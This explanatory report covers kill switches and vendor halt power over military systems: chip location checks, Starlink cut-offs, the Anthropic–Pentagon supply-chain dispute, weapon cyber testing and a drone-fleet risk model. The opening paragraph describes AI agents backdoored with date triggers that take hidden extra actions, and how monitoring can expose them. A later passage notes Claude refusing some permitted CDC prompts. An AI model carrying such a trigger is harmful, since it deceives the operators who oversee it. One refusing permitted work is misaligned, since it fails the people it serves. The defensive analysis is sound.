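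**Monitoring in service** can catch a trigger that testing missed. An independent circuit can watch for a receiver that falls silent while others still pick up headquarters' signals, or for a processor that draws unusual power. It can also check what an AI model tries to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes AI agents with backdoors triggered by an ordinary cue in their surroundings, which a filter on incoming messages can't remove unless its designer knows the trigger. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the cue was the date, and the agent took an extra action in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. Its visible replies looked normal, but monitoring its actions exposed the extra one. Testers can look for date triggers by setting the weapon's clock forward, year by year, and repeating the tests.

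Monitoring catches a backdoor too late if the enemy needs it to work only once. An air-defence crew that sees its radar shut down knows at once that something is wrong, but the missiles may be minutes away. Crews need a replacement that doesn't share the fault, such as an older version of the software stored offline or a spare control unit from another supplier.

### Off-switches in exported AI chips

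Some American lawmakers want controls built into AI chips to keep the chips from being smuggled into China. Their proposals differ in how much power over a chip they give to someone other than its owner.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require makers to add a way to check where an exported chip is. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow this check to use software, hardware or periodic inspection. The strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. Negotiators are considering adding the act to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December 2026.

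To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a one-time challenge and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge comes from less than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, the smuggler has to extract the chip's key and answer from an approved place.

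Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, wants to go further and require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans to introduce this bill in the new year. An expiring licence would work as an off-switch, because its issuer could stop the chip by not renewing the licence.

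The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately agreed that the company could implement them, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. It already sells a monitoring tool that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company announced tighter export safeguards on 30 November. These include requiring certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The objection that location checks are infeasible is therefore weaker than it was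 in March.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks the act is too lenient. The act allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler can prepare for unless they are unannounced, and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

Security is a stronger objection, though mainly to off-switches. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any, and argued the following month that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making that argument, but Strategic Air Command had the same concern about its missiles. The concern applies equally to chips that allied forces use to plan operations or analyse drone video.

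With expiring licences, a thief who has the signing key could issue new licences and keep smuggled chips running, which is a missed halt for the issuer. An enemy could cause a false halt just by blocking renewals, which may happen anyway to a force under jamming. If a licence lasts 30 days and chips renew it every day, a unit can lose contact for about four weeks before its chips stop, but a smuggler can run a stolen chip for just as long.

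A location check that can't stop the chip carries less risk. It can't cause a false halt, even if an enemy breaks it, but its replies may help the enemy find a military data centre. An army that buys such chips can ask for a version without the reporting function, or keep them on a closed network if the rules allow it. Before buying chips with an off-switch, it should ask who holds the key, how long the chips work without renewal and whether technicians can permanently disable the switch.

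## Limiting the power of vendors to switch a force off

A company can disable a customer's equipment even if the equipment's chips contain no off-switch. In spring 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where it would not start because someone had locked it remotely. An army that pays for its equipment can be just as dependent on a supplier.

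### How a supplier comes to hold halt power

| What the force relies on | How the supplier can stop it | When the force notices |
|---|---|---|
| An account, for example for satellite internet | Close it, or limit where it works | Within minutes |
| Hosted software, which runs on the supplier's own computers | Stop answering requests | Within minutes |
| A licence with an end date | Refuse to renew it | On that date |
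| Software updates | Stop sending them, or change what the next one does | After months, or at the next update |
| Spare parts | Stop shipping them | When stocks run out |

These arrangements can let a supplier stop a system at once, make it degrade over time by withholding updates and parts, or shape how the next version behaves. Each of these powers requires a different remedy, so a buyer needs to know which ones each supplier has.

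A service may also stop when the supplier doesn't want it to. In July 2025 a software failure at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off users worldwide for about two and a half hours, including Ukrainian units at the front. A month later, in a dispute over refugee benefits, the Polish president vetoed a law that provided the legal basis for Poland to pay for Ukraine's Starlink terminals. Ministers warned that the service might end, and the threat lasted for some weeks until a later law solved the problem.

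### Starlink in 2022

A Starlink terminal logs in to an account and reports its position, and SpaceX decides which areas its satellites serve. Accounts of the war often treat two separate events from September 2022 as one.

Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, lost their SpaceX connection as they approached. According to the corrected account by Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, coverage there was already off, the Ukrainians did not know this, and Musk declined their urgent request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson had first written that Musk ordered engineers to switch the coverage off.

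The other event, if it happened, was a real switch-off. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region while Ukrainian troops were advancing in autumn 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and a Ukrainian official said this stalled an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying the errors. Ukrainian officials had complained of outages along the front that autumn, which fits the report. But SpaceX was also restricting coverage to keep Russians from using it, so troops who advanced quickly may have left the served area.

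Planners could have discovered the gap in Starlink coverage near Crimea by sending a terminal there before the attack, but such a check cannot protect a force if the vendor switches off service during an offensive. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the US government, but not Ukraine, a contractual say over that service.

### The cut-off of Russian terminals in February 2026

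By January 2026, Russian units were using smuggled Starlink terminals at command posts and on attack drones. SpaceX could not block these terminals by location, because Russian and Ukrainian forces were often in the same area.

Ukraine and SpaceX responded in two steps. Around the start of February, SpaceX stopped serving terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than about 75 km/h, so they no longer worked on fast drones. Ukraine then drew up a whitelist of registered terminals, and within days SpaceX blocked the rest. Some Ukrainian soldiers who had bought their own terminals and not registered them in time also lost their connections. If registration misses 1 per cent of 50,000 friendly terminals, 500 of them lose service.

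Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russian command had collapsed and assaults had stopped in many sectors. Beskrestnov had helped to plan the measure, so he is not a neutral witness, but Russian military bloggers also complained of serious disruption. The news agency AFP estimated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gains since the summer of 2023. The institute thought Ukrainian forces were probably exploiting the cut-off.

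Other causes probably contributed. In the same week, Russia began slowing down Telegram, an app its troops used heavily. The Ukrainian operation had reportedly begun in late January, before the whitelist. Some of the ground may have held only small Russian groups that had slipped through the lines, so the maps may overstate how much Russia lost. Ukraine's gains were concentrated east of Zaporizhzhia, while Russian units lost Starlink along the whole front, so the cut-off cannot have been enough by itself.

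Russian units switched to radio bridges, cable, and older communications satellites that need larger dishes. These restored many links to fixed positions but were a poor substitute on moving vehicles and drones. How much capacity Russia has since recovered is uncertain.

Russia also attacked the whitelist. Ukrainian officials said that Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals in their own names. Ukrainian hackers said they had posed as a service that could reactivate Russian terminals and had collected the details of more than 2,000 terminals. A whitelist therefore needs the same care as a set of keys, because anyone who can edit it can restore an enemy's service by adding terminals or cause a false halt by removing them.

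### Anthropic and the US Department of War

A Starlink terminal works only while it is connected to SpaceX's satellites, but a customer can hold a complete copy of an AI model. The legal dispute over Anthropic's model, Claude, was partly about how much power a supplier keeps after handing over such a copy.

The other party was the US Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive,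 Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The reasoning came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its red lines had been crossed.

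Michael later described two incidents behind this fear. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

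A commander would worry about having to phone a company for permission to carry out an operation. Whoever answers could halt the operation by refusing, and an enemy could halt it by jamming the call.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Its sworn declarations, which the government did not rebut, explain why it could not stop a model already in use:

1. The company delivers a finished model to the department or a contractor.
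2. The department and the cloud companies that host the model test it, and the department decides whether to deploy it.
3. The deployed model does not change. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
4. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

The bans on the two uses existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

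### Two courts on the power to shape the next version

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about its terms. Lin reasoned that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that the department decides when to deploy one. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The day after the designation, Michael had told the company that a deal was "very close", which Lin found hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

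On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one. The court applied a different law, from 2018, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that motive is irrelevant under this law. They answered the kill switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", a phrase from the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny.

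Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could become a way to coerce suppliers.

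The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. majority found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

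On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not have stopped a deployed model. It can influence future versions, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any replacement supplier would have the same influence. A supplier that has accepted "all lawful uses" has less reason to exploit that influence. A new version can also stop work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone intended this.

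The department's worry about planning is also partly justified. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot safely plan around a use that the contract forbids, even if the software would allow it. An article in Lawfare accepts that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability, but argues that the designation exceeded what the law allowed.

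Hosted models are far easier to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government put export controls on them (Masnick 2026). An army that used either model over the internet would have lost access to it, regardless of what the company wanted.

### Shared intelligence, F-35s and Chinese drones

A government can also halt a force directly by withdrawing its own services. In early March 2025, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued at the White House, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that supplies Maxar's commercial satellite images. Aid and intelligence sharing resumed within about a week, after talks in Saudi Arabia. Russia retook most of the Ukrainian-held ground in its Kursk region at about the same time,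 but the Russian attack was already under way, so it is unclear how much the pause contributed.

That month, a rumour also resurfaced that the United States can remotely disable the F-35 fighters it has sold to allies. The American office that runs the programme and Belgium's chief of defence both denied that any kill switch exists. Nobody has produced evidence of one, although the denials can't rule out a secretly planted function.

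The known ways in which F-35 buyers depend on the United States would weaken a force more slowly than a remote shutdown. The aircraft need American spare parts, software and data files that help them recognise enemy radars. For most buyers, the data files come from a base in Florida. Without new files the aircraft still flies, but it becomes more vulnerable as the enemy changes its radars. Israel has negotiated more freedom to install its own systems and do its own maintenance. A Dutch defence official suggested in February 2026 that buyers could "jailbreak" the F-35 like an iPhone, but no air force is known to have done so, and modified software would not supply the missing parts.

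Chinese drone makers and the Chinese government have both restricted supply. DJI, the largest maker, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, yet both armies kept buying its drones through intermediaries. China has since tightened its export controls on drones and components. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio, which bought its batteries from China and had to ration them to one per drone. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while still supplying Russia. China denied this.

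In December 2025 the US communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though it later exempted some. Owners may keep the drones they already have. The rule makes future fleets less dependent on China, but existing drones will still need Chinese parts.

### Matching the remedy to the power

The harm from a vendor halt depends largely on how long the force must go without the system. If the system keeps working for w days after the vendor stops supplying it, and a replacement takes r days, the gap is r − w days, or zero if w is larger than r. The table uses 180 days for r because the department's order of March 2026 allowed 180 days to remove Claude. The values of w are invented.

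| Arrangement | Still useful after the supplier stops | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's computers | 0 days | 180 days |
| Own copy with a 30-day licence, just renewed | 30 days | 150 days |
| Own copy without a licence check | 300 days | None |
| Supplier's computers, with a second supplier's model ready in 5 days | 0 days | 5 days |

No remedy works equally well against all three powers.

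| Remedy | Power to stop at once | Power to let it decay | Power to shape the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Removes it, if the copy needs no licence check | No effect | Keeps the old version available |
| Escrowed code | Too slow | Useful, if the army has people who can maintain it | Lets the army build its own version |
| Several suppliers | Useful, if the second is already running | Useful | Lets the army compare versions and refuse one |
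| Contract terms | Weak in a crisis | Can require notice and stocks of parts | Can give a right to test and refuse |
| State control | Moves the power to the state | Moves the power to the state | Moves the power to the state |

**Local hosting** means running the software on the army's own machines. A copy in a commercial cloud is only partly local, because the cloud company can close the account. Satellite internet can't be hosted locally, so the remedy is a different kind of link.

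Under an **escrow** agreement, a third party holds the supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier stops its service. For an AI model, the escrow should include the weights. The weights are enough to run the model, but improving it also takes training data, computers and skilled staff. The escrow agent should be outside the reach of the supplier's government, because a government order that stops the supplier may also stop the agent.

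**Using several suppliers** helps least when one government controls them all. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping service in a given year, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.25 per cent. A 2 per cent chance that their government orders both to stop raises that figure to about 2.2 per cent. Such an order hardly matters to the United States, whose own government would give it, but it accounts for most of the risk that an ally with two American systems loses both.

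Contract terms can require long notice before a supplier suspends service, forbid suspension during operations, and require the supplier to declare every usage limit before the sale. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 asks American agencies to use such clauses. A court may award damages for a breach, but only after the battle. Contracts are more useful against the gradual decay of equipment, because a clause requiring two years of spare parts in the buyer's own warehouse takes effect before any dispute.

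**State control** can mean state-owned satellites or a legal power to compel a company. Hegseth threatened to use one such power, the American Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. Compulsion can keep a service running, but it is a poor way to get a trustworthy next version from engineers who object to the work. It also does not help a foreign customer. A government decided on the March 2025 pause, and no contract with a company would have prevented it.

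A vendor's power to shape the next version is the hardest to remove, because a buyer who refuses a suspicious update must keep using an ageing system. The buyer should keep the last trusted version ready to run and test each new one on real tasks before switching, including tasks the vendor is known to dislike, where a refusal is most likely. The buyer may still have reason for some distrust after good results, because tests rarely find a well-hidden trigger.

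### The case for letting vendors set limits

The limits suppliers set on how their products are used can also prevent serious wrongs. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Suppliers may also know better than their customers where a product fails, which was part of Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons. A government that uses machines to break the law relies on fewer people who might refuse, so the maker's refusal may be one of the few checks left.

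However, nobody elected the company's executives, and they see little of the military situation. They may also have business in the enemy's country, or give in to threats. The vendor is also a weak check. The Israeli unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere within days of the first press report, and the US department had other suppliers. Every measure that protects a force against a vendor halt also makes a vendor's objection easier to ignore.

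A supplier's veto works like an extra halt channel that can stop the force by itself. It makes a missed halt less likely when a government misuses its weapons, but a false halt more likely when the supplier is mistaken or under pressure. The timing of the veto affects both risks. If a company refuses to sell for a certain use, or announces that its next version will not support that use, the army has time to find another supplier and the public has time to debate the reasons. Cutting off a service during an operation may leave soldiers without communications under fire.

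The terms can therefore let a supplier set public limits before the sale and withdraw with, say, 12 months' notice, while giving it no way to stop a system in use. If misuse is too urgent to wait 12 months, the supplier should be able to take its evidence to an inspector general, a court or a parliamentary committee with the authority to order a halt. That body then needs either a key to the halt mechanism or a commander legally bound to obey its orders.

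## Testing a halt system and judging the evidence

The failure rates in a halt design are mostly guesses until testers measure them. Testers have to check five things separately, because the same behavior that makes a weapon pass one test can make it fail another. For example, a receiver that rejects every message accepts no forged orders but also misses all the genuine ones.

1. **Genuine orders get through.** Testers send valid orders at full range, under jamming, and to drones that have spent weeks out of contact.
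2. **False orders fail.** They send forged, altered, expired and replayed orders. They also fake the conditions for every built-in stop, such as a wrong position or a lost signal.
3. **The stopping action is safe.** They halt the drone in a turn, in a dive and on a low battery, then check where it comes down and whether the warhead is still armed.
4. **The force can restart.** They time the restart while an attack team, hired to play the enemy, keeps transmitting. No drone should resume without an order.
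5. **The sender learns the result.** They compare what each drone reports with what it did. The worst case is a drone that reports a halt and then attacks.

DTE&A, the Pentagon office for testing during development, sets similar goals for systems under cyber attack. A system should report enough about the attack for someone to deal with it both during and after the mission, and should recover any critical functions it loses.

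### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failure in n trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials that limit is 1 per cent, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the limit to 1.6 per cent.

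Running 30,000 trials takes a little over eight hours on a workbench at one order a second, but about four years in the air at 20 flights a day. A tester can therefore realistically support a claim of a very low failure rate for the receiver's electronics, but not for a drone flying under jamming.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending 300 orders to one drone on one afternoon mostly shows that this drone works in that weather. Testers should spread the trials across different drones, production batches, crews and places.

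Testing only the separate stages of a halt system gives a weaker limit on its failure rate than testing the complete chain. If each of five stages passes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1 per cent per stage, which adds up to 5 per cent for the chain. If the complete chain passes 300 trials, the limit is 1 per cent. Testers still need the separate tests to find out which stage failed.

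### Why clean trials say little about an attacker

An accidental bug, like a hidden trigger in a chip, can escape random tests. For example, a bug might make the receiver obey any order that contains a particular 32-bit number, even if the authentication tag is wrong. Only 1 in 4.3 billion random messages would trigger it, but an enemy who found the bug in a captured drone could trigger it every time. If the owner fixed it, the enemy would look for another.

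The 3/n rule therefore applies to accidents, not to an opponent who adapts. Evidence that the system can withstand such an opponent has to come from people who try hard to break it. They should have what a capable enemy might have, such as the design documents, a captured drone and several months to work.

Two attack teams working separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team found. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. They probably missed more than that, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

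### What attack teams have found in real weapons

The fullest public account of weapon cybersecurity tests is still *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found that nearly all the major weapons they tested during development had flaws that could defeat the weapon's mission. One team of two got into a weapon system in an hour and controlled it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

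Some of the findings show that attackers can cause a false halt without forging a halt order. Scanning a system for openings, a basic technique, shut down parts of some weapons. One team rebooted a weapon so that it briefly could not do its job, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another weapon, the intrusion alarm was always red, so nobody paid attention to it.

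Owners also failed to fix flaws they knew about. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. According to MeriTalk, an inspector general's audit of control systems found that all five Air Force bases it examined lacked people with the skills to fix some known weaknesses.

Some programme officials dismissed the weapon tests as unrealistic because the testers knew more about the system than an enemy would. Test organisations replied that this knowledge makes up for the testers' limited time. One team had only 41 hours with a weapon, while an enemy could spend years on it. The audit covered weapons in development, so their makers may have fixed some flaws before delivery.

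GAO reviewed the subject again in March 2021 and found some progress, but several contracts had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. An army that wants a secure halt link from a supplier has to put measurable requirements for it in the contract.

Radio attacks are more relevant to halt systems. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that in fiscal 2023 relatively simple cyber attacks by radio critically disrupted missions.

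### The latest official results

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable. Those that fell short did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) were judged survivable. The increase may be progress, but if the true rate were still 30 per cent, a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight.

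Only 3 of 13 systems were suitable for operations, partly because of unreliable hardware and software. Unreliable weapons stop by themselves, which makes it harder to distinguish an attacker's false halts from ordinary failures.

The same report notes that attack teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. This could be because defences have improved or because the teams lack people and tools, and DOT&E wants more resources for them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from fiscal 2019, had warned of a widening gap between these teams and foreign states' attackers. A weapon that withstands the teams' attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

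Some tests also leave out important parts of a system. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and the limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. If a halt link is among them, a good overall result is not evidence that the link is secure.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer major programmes than a year earlier carried out cyber assessments before key decisions. Among fast-track programmes, which are meant to take no more than five years, only 4 of 19 had completed or planned to complete the recommended assessments before moving on.

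The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some of the removed programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, but staff told GAO's auditors that the armed services might use the fast track to avoid some tests. Staff cuts also reduced DOT&E's cyber assessment programme from 10 civilian posts to 5, before it recovered to 9. DOT&E lacks some of the expertise it needs in electronic warfare, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO has not identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts.

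### AI that finds software flaws

As of late 2026, AI models can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them, for an average of about $152 per task. Models have improved considerably since then.

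A weapon's owner can search its source code for flaws before the weapon enters service, while an enemy usually has to capture a drone and extract the software. But the enemy needs only one usable flaw. A patch can also help the enemy, who can compare the old and new software to locate the flaw and then attack drones that have not yet been patched.

Finding flaws faster helps a weapon's owner only if repairs keep up. In 2018 one weapon programme told GAO that it was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing one could take months. Some deployed weapons receive patches only when they return to particular places. If AI finds 40 flaws a year and each takes 60 days to repair, the weapon will have six or seven known, unrepaired flaws on average. If it finds five a year, the average will be below one, but more flaws will remain undiscovered.

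Hurrying is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A similar mistake in a drone fleet could ground every drone or make them all reject genuine halt orders.

Suppose an enemy has a 0.2 per cent chance each day of using a newly found flaw to stop the whole fleet, and an untested patch has a 3 per cent chance of doing the same by accident. Testing the patch for 30 days before installing it leaves about a 6 per cent chance that the enemy stops the fleet first. Installing it everywhere at once carries the 3 per cent risk of an accidental stop. Installing it on a tenth of the fleet and waiting three days before installing it on the rest reduces the expected loss to about 0.9 per cent of the fleet, provided that any fault shows up within those three days. If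 half the faults stay hidden for longer, the expected loss is about 2.3 per cent, which is still the lowest of the three.

A small halt receiver also gives engineers less software to patch. They can prove mathematically that its code does what the specification requires, and AI makes such proofs easier to write. In 2015 an attack team spent six weeks trying and failing to break out of one part of the computer network on an uncrewed Little Bird helicopter, whose most important software had such proofs. A proof doesn't cover a mistake in the specification, a tampered chip or jamming, so testers still have to check for those.

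### Warning signs in service

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Possible attack | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stops | Software crashes or weak batteries | An enemy rehearsing a false halt | Preserve the logs and one affected drone. Look for a shared place, time, software version or production batch. |
| Rejected messages | Radio noise or outdated keys | Forgeries or replays | Sort them by reason. If a genuine order failed because of an old key, replace that unit's keys before it flies again. |
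| Clock drift | An ageing or very cold clock | False satellite time | Record the error before resetting the clock. Keep the drone on the ground if the error exceeds normal drift. |
| Operators who bypass checks | The check is slow or often fails | An insider preparing an attack | Ask why, without punishing those who answer. Fix the delay, then remove the bypass. |

A unit needs to know its normal rate of stops to notice an abnormal one. If a fleet averages two unexplained stops per 1,000 flights, chance alone will produce six or more in only about one of every 60 batches of 1,000 flights. A count that high is enough to justify an investigation, though not to prove an attack.

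Logs are also useful only if someone reads them. In several of the tests GAO reviewed, the system logs had recorded the attackers' actions, but the operators had not looked at them. A rise in reported incidents can be a good sign. Navy ships reported more incidents during exercises in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E credits the increase to an onboard cyber defence team and instructions handed out in advance.

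### Assessing a force of 1,000 drones

An assessment combines these figures, as in this invented example. An army has 1,000 drones, and all of them are flying in each of two situations. On the first day of an offensive, the enemy tries to stop them. Later, headquarters orders them to halt for a cease-fire.

Jamming cuts off 200 drones in both situations. During the offensive, 120 of them stay cut off long enough for their lost-link rule to send them home. At the cease-fire, 50 of the 200 attack before that rule takes effect. If a cause affects the whole fleet, its figure in the table is its probability multiplied by 1,000 drones.

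| Cause | Assumption | False halts | Missed halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 200 drones cut off | 120 | 50 |
| False position signals | 4% of drones land | 40 | 0 |
| Outdated keys | 2% reject the halt order | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong clock | 0.5% treat the order as expired | 0 | 5 |
| Broken halt receiver | 0.5% fail in each situation | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty update | 1% chance of stopping the fleet, 1% of blocking the order | 10 | 10 |
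| Hidden trigger in a chip | 0.5% chance of stopping the fleet, 0.2% of blocking the order | 5 | 2 |
| Stolen signing keys | 0.1% chance | 1 | 0 |
| Too few key holders in contact | 1% chance | 0 | 10 |
| Supplier's service stops | 0.4% chance | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **185** | **102** |

The totals are slightly too high because a drone affected by two causes is counted twice. If a missed halt does five times as much harm as a false one, the overall score is 185 + 5 × 102 = 695. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

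| Single change | False halts | Missed halts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 102 | 695 |
| Second link that reaches 70% of the jammed drones | 101 | 67 | 436 |
| Fresh keys before launch, leaving 0.2% outdated | 185 | 84 | 605 |
| Updates tried on 100 drones first | 176 | 93 | 641 |
| Second position source, cutting false landings to 0.8% | 153 | 102 | 663 |
| Signing keys ten times harder to steal | 184 | 102 | 694 |
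| Longer wait before a cut-off drone flies home | 125 | 142 | 835 |

The second link helps most because it reduces both errors. The longer wait halves the false halts from jamming but lets 40 more drones attack after the cease-fire, so the score gets worse. Better protection for the signing keys barely changes the result, and would beat the second link only if the enemy had about a 29 per cent chance of stealing the keys.

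Averages don't show the risk of losing every drone at once. The faulty update, hidden trigger, stolen keys and supplier together give about a 2 per cent chance that the whole force stops during the offensive. The second link doesn't reduce this risk, but trying updates on 100 drones before the rest cuts it to about 1 per cent. An army that could fight on with 800 drones but not without any should make that change first, especially since it costs little.

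Test flights cannot establish the chance of a stolen key or a hidden trigger, so the assessor should try different values for each and see whether the ranking changes. The ranking also depends on the share of drones that jamming cuts off, which is easier to measure. If that share were below about 7 per cent, fresh keys would help more than a second link. If 20 of 100 test flights through realistic jamming lose the link, the true share is probably between 13 and 29 per cent, which is high enough to justify buying the second link.

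## Weighing the effect on crises and first strikes

A halt mechanism that an enemy can trigger may cause its owner to lose a battle, and it may also make war more likely. If one government can switch off its rival's weapons, it gains by attacking first. The rival fears this and gains by attacking even sooner, so both may end up in a war that neither wanted.

The idea comes from nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow between two rational players as each fears what the other fears. The familiar illustration is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

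### When striking first pays

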